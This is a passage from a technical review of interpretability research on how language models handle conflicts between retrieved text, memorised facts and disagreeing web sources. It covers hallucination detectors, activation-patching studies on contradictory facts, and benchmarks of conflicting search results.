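Despite their names, the two scores do not isolate separate pathways for text and memory. The context score was higher for truthful responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. All the heads share the generated token's vector, so a response that closely resembles its source tends to score highly whichever head is measured.

The parametric score counts any change that a perceptron makes to the prediction, whether or not the change comes from a memorised fact. Truthful responses to questions that Llama 2 could also answer from memory, without documents, had lower parametric scores than hallucinations. Sun and colleagues take this as support for their account. Another explanation is that late layers have little left to change when text and memory agree, so the score may reflect how unsettled the prediction is.

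Interventions provide stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late perceptrons by ten. As controls, they made the same changes to the nearest other heads in the same layers and to perceptrons in neighbouring layers. Both interventions reduced the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the control changes did. These controls are better than CUB's, but the results show only that the components help to produce truthful text. The researchers did not check whether the model moved towards a memorised answer or became less coherent.

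They also built a detector that adds up the parametric scores of selected perceptrons and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads, with a weight for each group. Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a hallucinated response receives a higher score than a truthful one, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares the better of two versions of the detector with the best rival method in each case.

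| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best rival | Dolly, ReDeEP | Dolly, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

Dolly is a second set of questions, summaries and extraction tasks with accurate source texts. ReDeEP came first in all six comparisons, although its lead on RAGTruth was under 0.02 for both Llama 2 models. A version that splits the text into chunks produced five of the six best results, all except the one for Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth. This version uses attention to match each chunk of the response with a chunk of the source, then measures their similarity with a separate language model. A good part of ReDeEP's success may therefore come from comparing texts, which doesn't depend on any particular account of the pathways inside the model.

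On RAGTruth, the context score accounted for most of the detector's performance. In the version that scores each token, the context score alone reached 0.723 in Llama 2 7B, and adding the parametric score raised this to 0.733. The selected components also varied widely between models. For the same task, the detector used one copying head and ten perceptrons in Llama 2 7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 perceptrons in Llama 3 8B. Those 30 perceptrons are hard to describe as a group of late layers that store knowledge.

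To reduce hallucinations, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the perceptrons whenever the detector's score for a token passed a threshold. On RAGTruth, they multiplied the heads' outputs by five and the perceptrons' by 0.2. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the originals. Because the intervention changes both groups at once, we can't tell from this result how much each contributes.

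### Later detectors

Later studies of hallucination detection support the idea that a model's internal activity differs when it departs from its source, but they disagree about which signals matter. *InterpDetect* (2025) calculates the same kinds of scores in Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, and again finds that hallucinations tend to occur when the model uses the context little and relies heavily on memory. It uses scores from all heads and layers, so it does not identify a specific set of heads to compare with PH3's.

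*TPA* (2025) breaks down the probability of each generated word by source and finds that comparing the contributions of perceptrons and retrieved text is not enough to detect hallucinations reliably. Some signals reverse between related models. One is the contribution of the normalisation step, the rescaling that researchers usually treat as fixed when they divide a word's score among components. When the model writes a number, a large contribution from this step points to a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but to a factual answer in the 13-billion-parameter version.

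*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features that are easier to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B, one feature becomes active when the model adds an unsupported number or time, such as "at the age of 34" when the source does not mention an age. Here the model invents a detail missing from the source, whereas in the Poland prompt it has to choose between two available answers. A hallucination detector may therefore find different components from a study of conflicts.

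### Whether the components match

These findings and those from constructed prompts both emphasise attention heads that copy from the text, and both show important differences in later layers. They differ most on memory. Jin and colleagues found attention heads that carry the memorised answer from the position of the country's name, whereas Sun and colleagues attribute memory to multilayer perceptrons.

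The two accounts may describe different steps. A perceptron could retrieve a fact at one position, and an attention head could then carry it to the end of the prompt. The measurements also guarantee part of the disagreement. *ReDeEP* scores perceptrons for their use of memory and attention heads for their use of context, so it could not have found a memory head, even a decisive one, and PH3 could not have found a perceptron because it ranks only attention heads.

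Sun and colleagues do not compare their copying heads with the context heads found using constructed prompts, and neither do the papers on later detectors. The comparison would be fairly easy, because Jin and colleagues applied PH3 to the base version of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Researchers could run PH3 on the chat version and compare its top 32 context heads with the copying heads. Two random sets of 32 heads would share one head on average.

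Even a large overlap between PH3's context heads and the copying heads in *ReDeEP* would not show whether the interventions carry over to retrieved text, because *ReDeEP* selects copying heads by their weights, not by their effect on a particular text. Researchers would need to silence PH3's context heads while the model answers from genuine documents, and compare the result with silencing the copying heads and with silencing random heads from the same layers. They could restrict the test to contradictions, since RAGTruth's annotators marked these separately from unsupported additions. They would also have to check how the model answers without the document, to separate memorised answers from misreadings.

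## Contradictory facts stored inside one model

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied conflicts within a model's memory, where the prompt contains neither of the competing answers. They used further training to teach contradictory facts to four models (GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B), then applied the same interventions to facts about invented people and facts about real entities.

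### Invented people with two biographies

For the invented people, the researchers generated SynWikiBio, a set of short Wikipedia-style biographies. Half of its 2,000 people have one biography, and the other half have two that disagree about where the person studied or worked. Niels Cavalli, for example, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The names of the universities and companies are random letters, so the models could not have learned them before. Each name also begins with a different token, so the first token of an answer identifies the name.

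Pham and colleagues trained one copy of each model on all 3,000 biographies (the conflicted copy) and another on a single biography per person (the clean copy). To check that the conflicted copies had learned both answers, they gave the models the opening of a biography. The conflicted copy of GPT-2 XL assigned an average probability of 0.43 to one answer and 0.41 to the other, while the clean copy assigned 0.66 to the only answer it had learned. When they varied the wording, the conflicted copy of GPT-2 XL produced both answers for 48.6% of the people, and the conflicted copies of the other models did so for 64.7% to 68.6%.

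### Real entities from Wikipedia

The facts about real entities came from *DynamicQA*, which Marjanović, Yu and colleagues built to study conflicts within a model's memory. It has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about temporal facts and 694 about disputable facts. The researchers separated static from temporal facts by the number of edits recorded in Wikidata. For the disputable facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for cases in which one editor replaced a word and the next editor restored it. After filtering out synonyms, vandalism and obvious misinformation, they used the two words as rival answers.

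Marjanović and colleagues tested whether contradictory facts stored in a model are harder to override with a passage. Llama 2 switched to the answer in the passage in 78.4% of cases for static facts, 61.0% for temporal facts and 63.8% for disputable ones. Mistral and Qwen2 also switched most often for static facts and least often for temporal ones. The researchers concluded that retrieved text works worst for the facts that most need updating, and attributed this to competing answers in the model's memory.

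The evidence for that explanation is thin. Llama 2 adopted the passage's answer 17 percentage points less often for temporal facts than for static ones, but it stuck to a contradicted answer only 3 points more often. Some of the temporal passages may have been harder to read. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question without a passage and measured how much their meanings varied. If a model had stored several answers to temporal questions, its samples should vary more for those questions than for static ones. They varied slightly more in two models and slightly less in Llama 2. Dey and colleagues found that many of the temporal facts may never have changed.

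*ConflictBank* (2024) found no such resistance when experimenters trained models on contradictory claims. The training made models give their default answers less often but did not affect their ability to follow external evidence. *ConflictBank* used different models and questions from *DynamicQA*, so this result is not conclusive, but it is another reason to doubt that stored contradictions made the temporal facts harder to update.

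Pham and colleagues took 2,000 passages from *DynamicQA* and put the dataset's alternative answer into 1,000 of them. They trained the conflicted copy of each model on all 2,000 passages and the clean copy on only the unaltered ones.

### Patching between two copies of a model

To find the components that settle a conflict, Pham and colleagues used activation patching, which inserts a component's output from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three runs:

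1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save the output of the component they are testing.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in", to which the answer is "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the component now has its saved output from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer. Unlike in path patching, where the other heads keep their original outputs, later components respond to the change, so the result includes indirect effects.

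The choice of prompts can change the result considerably. When Zhang and Nanda used random noise to disrupt the subject of a sentence in GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were two to five times as high as when they replaced the subject with a similar one.

For Niels Cavalli, a suitable source would be a person with only one biography who also attended the University of Ukopnwm. But that person would have a different name, birthplace and employer, and the saved output may reflect those differences too. Patching between models avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why training on arithmetic makes Llama-7B better at tracking which object is in which box. They moved the outputs of selected heads from the trained model into the original, and one group of heads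 was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Copies that share a base model can therefore use each other's internal outputs.

Pham and colleagues applied the method as follows:

1. The clean copy, which has learned only about Ukopnwm, reads the opening of Cavalli's biography. The researchers save the output of an attention layer or of selected heads.
2. The conflicted copy reads the same opening. The researchers keep the example only if it answers "Ohfgrgr".
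3. The conflicted copy reads the opening again, with the saved output inserted at the last position before the answer.

The steering success rate is the share of these examples in which the answer changes to "Ukopnwm". For single layers and invented people, patching between models gave similar results to patching within one model in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama, patching between models succeeded less often (0.619 against 0.726). For real entities, the researchers patched only between models, because they could not easily find a second prompt with the same answer and no conflict.

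### Late layers and selected heads

Pham and colleagues first read each model's prediction after every layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of the clean and conflicted copies became more certain at the same pace until about layer 40. After that, the clean copy's predictions continued to become more certain, while the conflicted copy began to divide its probability between competing answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

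These readings come from the invented people. The evidence for real entities comes from patching, which worked best at one of the last four layers for both kinds of entity in every model.

Studies of conflicts between a text and memory also point to later layers, but this match is not very informative about pathways because the output of a late layer feeds almost directly into the final scores. Inserting a late-layer output that already favours "Ukopnwm" can therefore change the answer even if the model normally makes the choice earlier.

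The best layer to patch also differed between invented people and real entities in Qwen, though not in Llama or OPT. In Qwen, the last layer was best for invented people and the third from last was best for real entities. Patching the last layer changed only 14.6% of the answers about real entities, compared with 27.4% for the third from last. Choosing the layer based on invented people would therefore have lost about half of the possible effect on real entities.

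The results also match in that intervening on selected heads worked better than intervening on a whole layer. For each question, the researchers patched the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer, about as many as one layer contains. They also tried JUICE, which adds the saved outputs of chosen heads back in a second run. For JUICE, they chose the heads that contributed most to the wanted answer and amplified them by a factor of five. The table gives the steering success rates.

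| Model | One layer, invented | One layer, real | 30 heads, invented | 30 heads, real | JUICE, invented | JUICE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.214 | 0.141 | 0.681 | 0.478 | 0.960 | 0.777 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.619 | 0.425 | 0.805 | 0.526 | 0.915 | 0.573 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.665 | 0.303 | 0.978 | 0.611 | 0.994 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.586 | 0.274 | 0.921 | 0.354 | 0.839 | 0.483 |

Patching 30 heads worked better than patching a layer in all eight comparisons, but the heads had two advantages. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the heads could come from any layer. They also chose the heads separately for each question, but chose one layer for the whole dataset. Patching only the top five heads within a layer was less successful than patching the full layer.

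The high rates for JUICE are partly a result of how the researchers chose the heads. They picked heads that raised the score of the wanted answer on the same prompt, so amplifying those heads should make that answer more likely. Li and colleagues, who devised JUICE, had chosen heads using a few separate examples. The rates in the table show that some heads' outputs still contain the wanted answer when the model gives the competing one. They are weaker evidence that those heads normally determine which answer the model gives.

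### Lower success for real entities

All three methods in the table worked less well for real entities. For single layers, the success rate fell by 7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, 19 in Llama, 36 in OPT and 31 in Qwen. With nearly 500 examples in each condition, these drops are too large to be sampling error. But the researchers ran each experiment once, so it's unclear how much the rates would vary if they trained the models again.

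Pham and colleagues conclude that conflicts about real entities are inherently harder to overwrite by patching. Their results were more mixed when they silenced the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer. Success was lower for real entities than for invented people in GPT-2 XL (0.434 versus 0.646) and Qwen (0.331 versus 0.425), but slightly higher in Llama (0.462 versus 0.432) and OPT (0.516 versus 0.476). Whether real entities are harder to steer therefore depends on the intervention as well as the model.

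### Heads that favour only one answer

Pham and colleagues trace part of the gap to specialised attention heads. For each question, they listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two competing answers, then removed any head that was on both lists. Each remaining head contributes strongly to only one of the answers.

| Model | Specialised heads per question, invented | Specialised heads per question, real |
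|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 13.40 | 10.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.51 | 4.99 |
| OPT-2.7B | 13.93 | 7.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.34 | 5.29 |

The abstract describes specialised heads as far more common for invented entities, but the ratio is only about 1.3 to 2. The researchers suggest that fewer heads were devoted to a single answer for real names because those names had appeared many times, in uncontrolled ways, in the models' original training text.

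Even for invented people, the two lists shared more than half of their heads. A head that raises the scores of both Ukopnwm and Ohfgrgr may help the model name universities in general. Silencing it would then harm both answers, which would explain why silencing all 30 heads often failed. When the researchers silenced only the specialised heads, success on invented people rose from 0.476 to 0.994 in OPT and from 0.432 to 0.840 in Llama. For real entities, silencing only these heads was slightly less successful than silencing all 30 in both models.

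Restricting JUICE to specialised heads improved its results in both settings. With the restriction, JUICE changed 73.2% of the answers about real entities in Llama and 87.1% in OPT, up from 57.3% and 68.4%. The rates for invented people were still higher, at 98.8% and 99.8%.

There may also be fewer specialised heads for real entities because of how Marjanović and colleagues chose the substitute answers. For static and temporal facts, a program looked for the entity most similar to the true answer. The model may represent similar names in similar ways, so a head that raises the score of one would often raise the score of the other. The invented names had no such similarity by design.

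SynWikiBio is also much more repetitive than *DynamicQA*. Its 3,000 biographies share only 25 universities, so each university appears in about 120 biographies, and a model has many opportunities to learn a distinct output for a name like Ukopnwm. Every conflict in SynWikiBio concerns a university or a company, while the questions in *DynamicQA* cover many more kinds of fact. Researchers could test both explanations by giving the invented people a wider range of attributes and rival answers that resemble each other.

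### The search for a common set of heads

If a model had a general mechanism for settling conflicts, the same heads should matter for most questions. Pham and colleagues took the heads that ranked in the top 30 for either answer on at least half of the questions, and patched the same set every time.

| Model | Heads in the fixed set | Success, invented | Success, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
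| Llama-3.2-1B | 27 | 0.469 | 0.293 |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 | 0.331 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 0.515 | 0.142 |

They interpret these rates as evidence against a universal circuit. In their account, separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and the circuit with the stronger signal determines the answer. They add that their search was coarse and that better methods might still find a shared circuit.

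The result for GPT-2 XL is weak evidence, because five of its 1,200 heads would probably have a small effect in any case. In Llama and Qwen, the fixed sets were nearly as large as the sets of 30 the researchers chose for each question. On invented people, the fixed sets achieved 58% and 56% of the larger sets' success. That is too low for a single mechanism to be handling every conflict, but it suggests that different questions share many of the same heads. Some of these shared heads may just help to name a university or company and have no particular role in conflict.

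This experiment could also have tested whether the heads that matter for invented people matter for real entities too, because both conflicted copies of a model start from the same base. The paper's table lists one number of heads per model, which suggests that the researchers used the same heads for both datasets, but they do not specify which dataset the heads came from. They show that the important heads are mostly in late layers in both settings, but not how many the two settings share.

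### Real names in constructed conflicts

The larger problem is that the contradictions about real entities are mostly constructed too. For static and temporal facts in *DynamicQA*, a program chose the second answer. Only the disputable facts, which make up 12% of the questions, have two answers proposed by Wikipedia editors. If Pham and colleagues sampled all three kinds in proportion, nearly nine in ten of their real-entity conflicts had a program-chosen answer. They also trained the models on both answers. The experiment therefore compares invented people with real entities, and reveals little about the difference between constructed and naturally occurring conflicts.

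In many cases, the models may not have known the original answer either. Dey and colleagues corrected an error in the scoring code for *DynamicQA* and found that three models with 7 billion parameters could answer only 12% to 23% of the static and temporal questions without a passage. Pham and colleagues used smaller models, so for most questions the further training probably supplied both the true answer and the conflicting one, as it did for Niels Cavalli.

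Facts that a model learns in this way may not resemble those it learned in its original training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each false claim. The model often represented the claims much like genuine knowledge, but claims that contradicted basic facts about the world could still be distinguished from it. Varied documents were important for getting the model to use a claim in related contexts. Pham and colleagues showed their models far less varied text, 20 or 40 times over, so the contradictions may be stored more shallowly than those a model learns from millions of web pages.

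The scoring may also have lowered the success rates for real entities. In describing their data, Pham and colleagues write that they judged answers about invented people by the first token and answers about real entities by the full name, but they later describe predicting the next token in both cases. If they did require the full name, the test was harder for real entities. Suppose that patching produces the right first token in 60% of cases for both kinds of entity, but the model completes the name correctly in only 70% of those cases. The success rate would then be 60% for invented people and 42% for real entities, even if the model settled the conflict the same way for both.

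A completion rate of about 69% would explain the whole drop for single layers in Llama. In OPT and Qwen, the rate would have to be below 50%, which seems low for names the models had just learned. Stricter scoring should also have made silencing heads less successful, yet silencing worked slightly better for real entities in Llama and OPT. Scoring could therefore account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Scoring both datasets on the first token would show how much.

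Another weakness of patching between models is that it assumes the clean and conflicted copies work alike apart from the conflict. On invented people without a conflict, the two copies gave the same top answer every time in three models and 85.6% of the time in GPT-2 XL. Pham and colleagues report no such check for *DynamicQA*. If the copies differed more on that dataset, the inserted outputs would fit less well. But JUICE, which doesn't use a second copy, also became less successful.

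Pham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings on SynWikiBio generalise to real-world conflicts. The late layers and the advantage of selected heads support this for real names. They caution that contradictions introduced by further training may differ from those that arise naturally in the original training, and that this may explain part of the gap. They are referring to SynWikiBio, but the caution applies equally to the passages from *DynamicQA*. They also did not intervene on multilayer perceptrons, which other researchers have linked to stored facts.

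### Changes learned in the original training

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied facts that had changed in the real world, without adding anything to the models' memory. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", where the right answer depends on the year. They identified the components needed for such facts in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and those needed for facts that never change, then looked for attention heads that mattered only for the changing facts.

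Two of these "temporal heads" were found in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, in layers 15 and 18 of 32. Silencing both lowered the average probability of the right answer for the year from 29.7% to 25.6%, but hardly affected the probability for facts that never change (61.8% to 61.7%). In Phi-3-mini, silencing a single head lowered the probability for facts tied to a year from 35.4% to 26.0%. Without these heads, the models often chose an answer that was right for another year, such as an earlier president.

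These effects are modest, but they come from the middle of the network, whereas Pham and colleagues found the important heads near the end. The methods may account for the difference. Pham and colleagues ranked heads by what they add directly to the final score, which would miss any head that links the year to the president by acting through later heads. The tasks also differ, because a year in the prompt indicates which stored answer the model should give, while the opening of Cavalli's biography gives no reason to prefer either university.

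A closer comparison would train the model further on invented people who have a different employer each year, then use dated prompts to ask where they worked. If silencing the temporal heads made the model name an employer from the wrong year, the same heads would be handling both the real changes from the original training and the invented ones.

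## Web sources that disagree with each other

When two texts in the prompt contradict each other, a model can copy either answer. The context heads found with Poland-type prompts help explain why a model follows a text instead of its memory, but not which of two texts it follows.

Suppose one passage gives the answer "two" and another gives "three", and the context heads add 4 to the score of each. If the model also has a weak memory of "three" that adds 1 to its score, then "three" leads by 1. Silencing the context heads lowers both scores by 4, so "three" still leads by 1. If the prompt had contained only the passage with "two", that answer would have led by 3, and silencing the same heads would have changed the model's answer to "three".

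Memory can therefore break a tie, but so can the order of the passages or the wording of one of them. Swapping the passages isolates the effect of order. Let G₁ be the lead of "three" when its passage comes first and G₂ its lead when that passage comes second. If the effects simply add up, then

effect of order = (G₁ − G₂) / 2

everything else = (G₁ + G₂) / 2

If an answer has a lead of +3 with the passages in one order and −1 with the order reversed, order contributes 2. The remaining 1 could come from the model's memory or from a more convincing passage, and an experimenter would have to silence the memory heads to find out which.

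### Contradictions that Wikipedia editors flagged

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) collects contradictions from Wikipedia, where editors can tag an article as inconsistent with itself or with another article. The researchers judged 130 of 261 tags valid and wrote 253 questions from those 130. One article gave both two and three as the number of monks who know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. The disagreements and the prose are natural, apart from small edits that let each passage stand alone, but annotators chose the passages by hand, not with a search system.

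An answer counted as correct only if it gave both versions, presented them as contradictory and showed no preference. People graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. The table also shows how often a model's answer matched at least one of the two versions when the model was given no passage.

| Model | Memory matches a version (%) | Correct, no hint (%) | Correct, told to consider contradictions (%) |
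|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 54.2 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.2 | 4.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 56.3 | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60.4 | 6.3 | 10.4 |

These models are now mainly of historical interest. Most of their answers gave one version and ignored the other.

About 36% of the contradictions are implicit, so a reader has to reason to notice them. For example, one passage states how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other gives 1,959 people on board and 1,195 deaths, which implies a different number of survivors. With the hint, Llama-3-70B answered 55.9% of the explicit cases correctly and 28.3% of the implicit ones, as graded by an automatic judge on all 253 questions. Swapping a name creates only explicit contradictions. In an implicit one, a rival answer may not appear in the text, so an attention head that copies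 words cannot copy that answer.

When asked directly whether the passages conflicted, GPT-4 found the contradiction in about 88% of cases. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages to agree, it classified only 44% of the pairs as free of conflict and made up reasons why the rest conflicted. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from a tendency to report a conflict when asked about one.

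Swapping the two passages hardly changed the scores, so the researchers concluded that order had no effect. But their scoring could easily miss an order effect, because a model that always repeated the earlier passage would be rated "partially correct" in both orders.

### Which version memory would favour

GPT-4 had the highest share of memory matches and gained least from the hint, which fits the idea that models favor the version they remember when sources disagree. The scores cannot confirm this, because an answer that gave either version alone counted as partially correct. The idea gets some support from Xie and colleagues, who found confirmation bias in GPT-4, and from Kortukov and colleagues, who found that models keep an old answer more often when the passage mentions it.

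A model's own memory may contain both versions of a disputed fact. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,094 disagreements from little-read web documents and asked 32 models about them without supplying any text. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The strongest model, Kimi-K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both for 45.0%.

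Models recalled both versions more often when the rarer one appeared in more documents, but favoured the common one when the counts were unbalanced. If models use memory to choose between conflicting sources, they probably favour the version that appears most often on the web. However, a model that gives one date may have learned the other and rejected it. Pan and colleagues also did not test what happens when the documents are in the prompt.

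### How often search results disagree

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how common such conflicts are by entering 1,510 questions into Google, all of which earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous. For about 25% of the questions, the top ten results supported more than one answer. For example, the results for when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out gave 2 July 2011, 17 June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. The resulting dataset, QACC, meets all three criteria for a natural conflict.

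The 25% figure uses a loose definition that counts any two different answers as a conflict. One annotator labelled each question, and agreement with an expert on whether a conflict existed was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators also saw only Google's short extracts, which can leave out why answers differ. In an example from *DRAGged into Conflicts*, the extracts give 1933, 1937 and 1955 as answers to "When did Toyota first come?", but the full articles show that the dates refer to different events in the company's history.

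Three models of 2024 gave the exact expected answer less often when the results conflicted:

| Model | Conflicting results (%) | Consistent results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.8 | 53.1 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 42.5 | 52.0 |

The two groups contain different questions, so the gap may not come from the conflict alone. Nearly 40% of "how" questions led to conflicting results, compared with about 20% of "who" questions, and "how" questions may be harder even when sources agree.

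### The cause of a disagreement

The reason sources differ determines whether a model should choose one answer, combine several or report a dispute. Expert annotators for *DRAGged into Conflicts* read an average of 9.2 search results for each of 458 questions and sorted the questions by the cause of the disagreement.

| Category | Questions | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | Answers directly, without hedging |
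| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combines the partial answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describes the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefers the most recent figure |
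| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the unreliable source |

A prompt with a swapped name resembles only the misinformation category, which has five questions. Even the error in that category's example is less arbitrary than a swap, because the wrong source gives the season's end date, 30 May, instead of its start date, 4 April 2017. The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so the counts don't show how common each cause is on the web. But real misinformation seems hard to collect from search results. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues built a larger test of 736 questions, mostly with live web results, in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025). They still had to add 100 curated cases for kinds of conflict that a search doesn't reliably return.

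In the complementary category, both sources can be right. Buses may be faster in a city with bus lanes and slower elsewhere, so an intervention that makes the model pick one passage would make the answer worse. With outdated information, the sources may all have been right when they were written. The results for same-sex marriage give 35, 37 and 38 countries, and a model needs the dates of the pages to choose among them. The Poland prompt has no date, so experiments on it cannot find components that use one.

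Without special instructions, the models followed the expected behaviour on 59.4% (Gemma 3 27B) to 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning) of questions. Gemini's score ranged from 83.3% for complementary information to 36.2% for conflicting opinions, where it often gave only one view or heavily favoured one. When Gemini first had to name the type of conflict, its score on conflicting opinions rose to 73.3%, but its score on questions without conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

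Telling the models the true category raised the overall scores to between 87.6% and 90.6%. So the models could usually write the right kind of answer when given the category, and much of the difficulty was in recognising which kind was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the answers, which may have biased the scores towards its own, although its verdicts matched people's on 89 of 100 examples.

### Unequal reliability

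Invented passages usually come without a source, whereas search results come from sites that vary in trustworthiness. QACC's annotators most often chose the answer that the most results supported, but also considered the source and their own knowledge. Simple rules about sources don't work well for models. When Liu, Ning and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only results from trusted sites, its word-overlap score fell from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicting results. On the other questions, the score fell from 70.1 to 63.6, probably because the filter also removed useful pages.

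Counting sources can also lead to a wrong answer. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that the law bans only importing and selling gum. When told that its sources conflicted, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages supported that answer.

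### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have trouble reporting disagreement. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) built 269 questions with conflicting answers from fact-checking data about climate and health. For some questions, only certain pairs of answers conflict. For instance, greenhouse gases can't have caused both 0.45°C and 0.8°C of warming, but dogs, cats and ferrets can all test positive for the coronavirus. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had difficulty telling conflicting pairs from compatible ones. They chose a single answer, tried to reconcile answers that exclude each other, or declined to answer.

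In *ConflictScore*, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports from real web pages that disagreed on controversial questions. In every setting, at least half of the claims in the reports were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge lowered this share only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. However, the measure can be unfair to a balanced report that attributes one view to one page and the opposite view to another, because each half can count as a one-sided claim.

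Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mixed collection of 5,781 items. On questions with one right answer, the models' accuracy was 42% to 44% when the conflict emerged only through reasoning, 39% to 62% for misinformation and 62% to 68% for conflicts that arose over time. The misinformation is mostly artificial, and GPT-5 generated part of it and also scored best on it.

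The news articles and arguments about disputed claims are closer to natural conflict. For these, Yang and colleagues measured how unevenly a summary draws on its sources, from 0 (equally) to 100 (one source only). The three models scored 30 to 34, close to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's score of 37.

### Real and invented disagreements in the same model

*ConflictScore* compares real and invented conflicts most directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to decide whether a set of documents both supported and contradicted a claim. It detected 93.5% of the conflicts among real web pages and 88.3% to 94.0% of the conflicts in three sets with invented falsehoods. When there was no conflict, it was right in 83.5% of cases in the real set and 93.7% to 100% in the other three. Real text produced a higher rate of false alarms, though the real set has only 79 cases without a conflict and some labels are wrong.

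The similar detection rates are weak evidence of how a model chooses between sources, because Gemini never had to choose. It compared each document with the claim separately, and a fixed rule then combined the results.

Liu, Ning and colleagues tested the same trained versions of Phi-3 on QACC and on search results with swapped names. One version had learned from QACC's labels to identify and ignore "perturbed" passages. On real conflicts, its rate of exact answers was 6.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. When half the passages contained swapped names, the rate was 1.5 points lower. The researchers attribute the harm to the difference between natural and synthetic conflicts. But the training didn't help with swapped names either, so it may have taught the model little. Training on human explanations helped on both kinds of material, including questions with unaltered passages,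 so the gain was not specific to conflict.

### Signals inside the model

No published study appears to have located attention heads that resolve conflicts between sources in natural text. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who examined Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors and repeated the main analyses on GPT-OSS-20B.

They trained probes to distinguish prompts with conflicting passages from consistent versions of the same prompts. For most kinds of conflict, the probes separated the two well in middle and late layers, with an AUC above 0.85. However, they made most of the consistent versions by removing passages, so a probe could succeed by detecting shorter prompts.

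They also measured whether the model leans towards one passage. If c is the vector for the prompt with all the passages, a_i the vector for passage i alone, and μ the average of the a_i, the lean towards passage i is

b_i = cos(c − μ, a_i − μ)

The combined vector leaned towards the first passage in every layer, and the summaries also favoured that passage. For documents about different people or places with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama's answer, compared with roughly a third for an even split. For disputed opinions, its share was 35%, compared with about 22% for an even split. Whichever passage came first still had an advantage after the passages were shuffled.

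To counter this lean, the researchers added a fixed vector that points from the average c towards the average μ. Llama's accuracy on conflicts over time rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, but GPT-OSS-20B's rose only from 63.2% to 64.1%. The vector may do more than correct for order, because averaging over many prompts removes most of the detail specific to each passage. The remainder could largely be the difference between prompts with several passages and prompts with one. A different vector, meant to increase reliance on the text as a whole, raised Llama's accuracy to 34.7%, so most of Llama's gain did not require rebalancing the passages.

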